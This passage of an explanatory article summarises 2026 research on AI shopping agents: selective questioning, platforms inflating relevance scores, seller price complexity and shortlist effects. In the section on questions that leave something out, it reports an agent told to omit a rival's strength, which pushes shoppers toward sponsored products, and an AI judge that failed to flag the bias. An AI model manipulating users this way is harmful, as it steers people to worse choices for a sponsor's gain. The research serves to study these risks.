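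The agent needs the complete record of an item, or another source such as guest reviews. Raising k2, the most attributes a platform may show, doesn't guarantee a complete record, because the platform doesn't have to use the extra space. If it can send the agent a partial record, it can omit any mention of the noise, just as it would for a person. To ensure the agent gets the complete record, k1, the fewest attributes the platform may show, has to rise until it covers the whole item.

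The agent must also learn the user's tastes, resist exaggeration, work out prices correctly and present its findings without misleading her. Four papers from 2026 examine these steps using theory or synthetic data, and none observed real shoppers.

### Questions that leave something out

A platform's agent can favour a product through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better on another attribute, and their battery life is the same. The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

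| Simulated shopper | Weight on A's strength | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery | Answer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | Comfort | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | Comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 |

Both shoppers answer honestly, and a separate recommender reasonably suggests B to both, although B is right only for the second. The recommender has no data on which product has a sponsor, so checking it for bias would reveal nothing.

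*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* reports that, in its main test of 40 cases, sponsored products won 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% when the questioner was instructed to leave out the rival's strength. The one-sided questions made 12 choices worse and none better. An AI judge checked 20 of the one-sided conversations and rated the recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all of them, though five had led to substantially worse choices. The judge did detect the problem when asked whether the conversation had covered the main trade-off.

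A more elaborate safeguard calculated how bad a recommendation could be, given everything the shopper had not said, and had the agent ask a neutral question if the risk was too high. It worked, but no better than asking the neutral question at the start. A user can protect herself in the same way by telling the agent what she cares about before it asks.

### Platforms that exaggerate to an agent

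A user might trust an independent agent more, especially one that collects offers from several competing platforms. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models this arrangement. Each platform recommends an item and reports its relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform can exaggerate this score, and the agent learns the true relevance only of the item the user consumes.

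If the agent takes the reports at face value, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect 1, because none can gain by claiming less. The agent then learns nothing from the reports and chooses at random. Although competition gives the user access to more items, the user has no way to find the good ones.

The agent can do better by tracking how much each platform has exaggerated to this user and subtracting that amount from future reports. Suppose a platform always claims 1 for items worth 0.6, and after each purchase the agent moves its correction a fifth of the way from its current value to the actual exaggeration of 0.4. It subtracts 0.08 after one purchase and about 0.36 after ten, so it then treats a claim of 1 as roughly 0.64. This works even if the platform never becomes honest, as long as it exaggerates by a fairly steady amount.

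But each purchase tests only one platform. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which the user's original platform offers items worth 0.5, a new one offers items worth 1, and thirty others offer worthless items. Every platform claims that its items are worth 1. Over her first sixteen choices, the user gets an average value of less than 0.1, though she would have got 0.5 by staying with her original platform. Zheng and colleagues prove that the amount of experience a user needs before this method benefits her can grow in proportion to the number of platforms.

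In the synthetic market, checking credibility left users better off than on their original platform by an average of 0.048 after 4,096 rounds, but about a third of users still lost. The average was negative after 64 rounds, which is more hotel bookings than many people make in decades. An agent for short videos would gather experience much faster. In a second simulation based on Amazon product data, checking credibility again helped, but the 95% interval for the gain over staying on the original platform ran from −0.016 to 0.0004. The platforms in that simulation differed less in what they could offer, so users had less to gain from comparing them.

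### Complicated prices

Sellers can also adapt to the mistakes an agent makes. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026), two simulated sellers offer subscriptions with setup charges, usage allowances and credits to Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Each seller chooses how much to add to the monthly price and whether to state its terms plainly, reorder them or express them in units the buyer has to convert. All the terms are true and complete.

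Ning compares two ways of helping this buyer. In the first, the model turns each contract into a calculation, and a calculator works out the totals and picks the better offer. In the second, the model receives the correct totals and makes the choice itself. The first method found the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second. It also left the buyer better off when Ning gave every combination of prices and wording equal weight.

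The ranking reversed when the sellers could choose their prices and wording in response. Ning looked for combinations in which neither seller could profit by changing its own price or wording, and used the one that was worst for the buyer. The buyer's surplus, which is the value of what she buys minus its price and a small charge for computing, was 53 units with the correct totals and 33 with the calculator.

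Accuracy can be a misleading measure because it ignores the size of mistakes. In Ning's illustration, a buyer chooses among offers worth 100, 99 and 0. Picking the best 90% of the time and the worst otherwise averages 90, while picking the best only 80% of the time and the second-best otherwise averages 99.8. Sellers can worsen this problem if they can set prices where the agent's mistakes are most profitable.

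The reversal is uncertain, because when Ning resampled the subscriptions and solved the game again, the difference ranged from 13 units in favour of the calculator to 34 in favour of the totals. Stronger models should make fewer of these errors. Ning proves that if a buyer always calculates correctly and ignores presentation, a seller who pays even a little to complicate its terms gains nothing. Until agents can do this, a rule that makes sellers state a reliable total could help them as well as people.

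### A good shortlist can still lead to a bad choice

Even an agent that ranks products perfectly can harm the user if it leaves the final comparison to them. Guo and colleagues assume that people comparing two products give extra weight to price or quality, whichever differs more in percentage terms. How good a product looks therefore depends partly on the alternative shown beside it.

In an invented example, product A is worth $100 to a shopper, B $80 and C $40. When the price differences stand out, she gives quality only half its proper weight. At first she sees A and C. An AI assistant then finds B on another site, the sellers cut their prices, and the assistant shows her the two products that are best for her.

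| What she compares | Prices | How good they seem | What she buys | Her actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | $30 and $5 | 50 − 30 = 20 and 20 − 5 = 15 | A | $70 |
| A and B | $28 and $16 | 50 − 28 = 22 and 40 − 16 = 24 | B | $64 |

She ends up $6 worse off, even though A is still on the list, is still the best choice and costs $2 less. Guo and colleagues call this the "alignment paradox" and prove that it can occur when sellers set their prices strategically. Shoppers as a group can still gain from the assistant while some lose this way. An assistant that anticipated her comparison could avoid the problem by showing her only A, or by putting a different product beside it.

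An agent that picks the product itself, and asks only for approval, avoids the distorted comparison. In the example, it would choose A and she would gain $72. But because the agent gives quality its full weight, the makers of better products may be able to charge more. Guo and colleagues find that when the platform sells the two better products and the agent can also find the cheapest one elsewhere, adding the agent never benefits both the platform and shoppers as a group. Shoppers gain if the cheap product is a close enough substitute, and lose if it isn't. This design earns the platform at least as much as any other AI design they compare.
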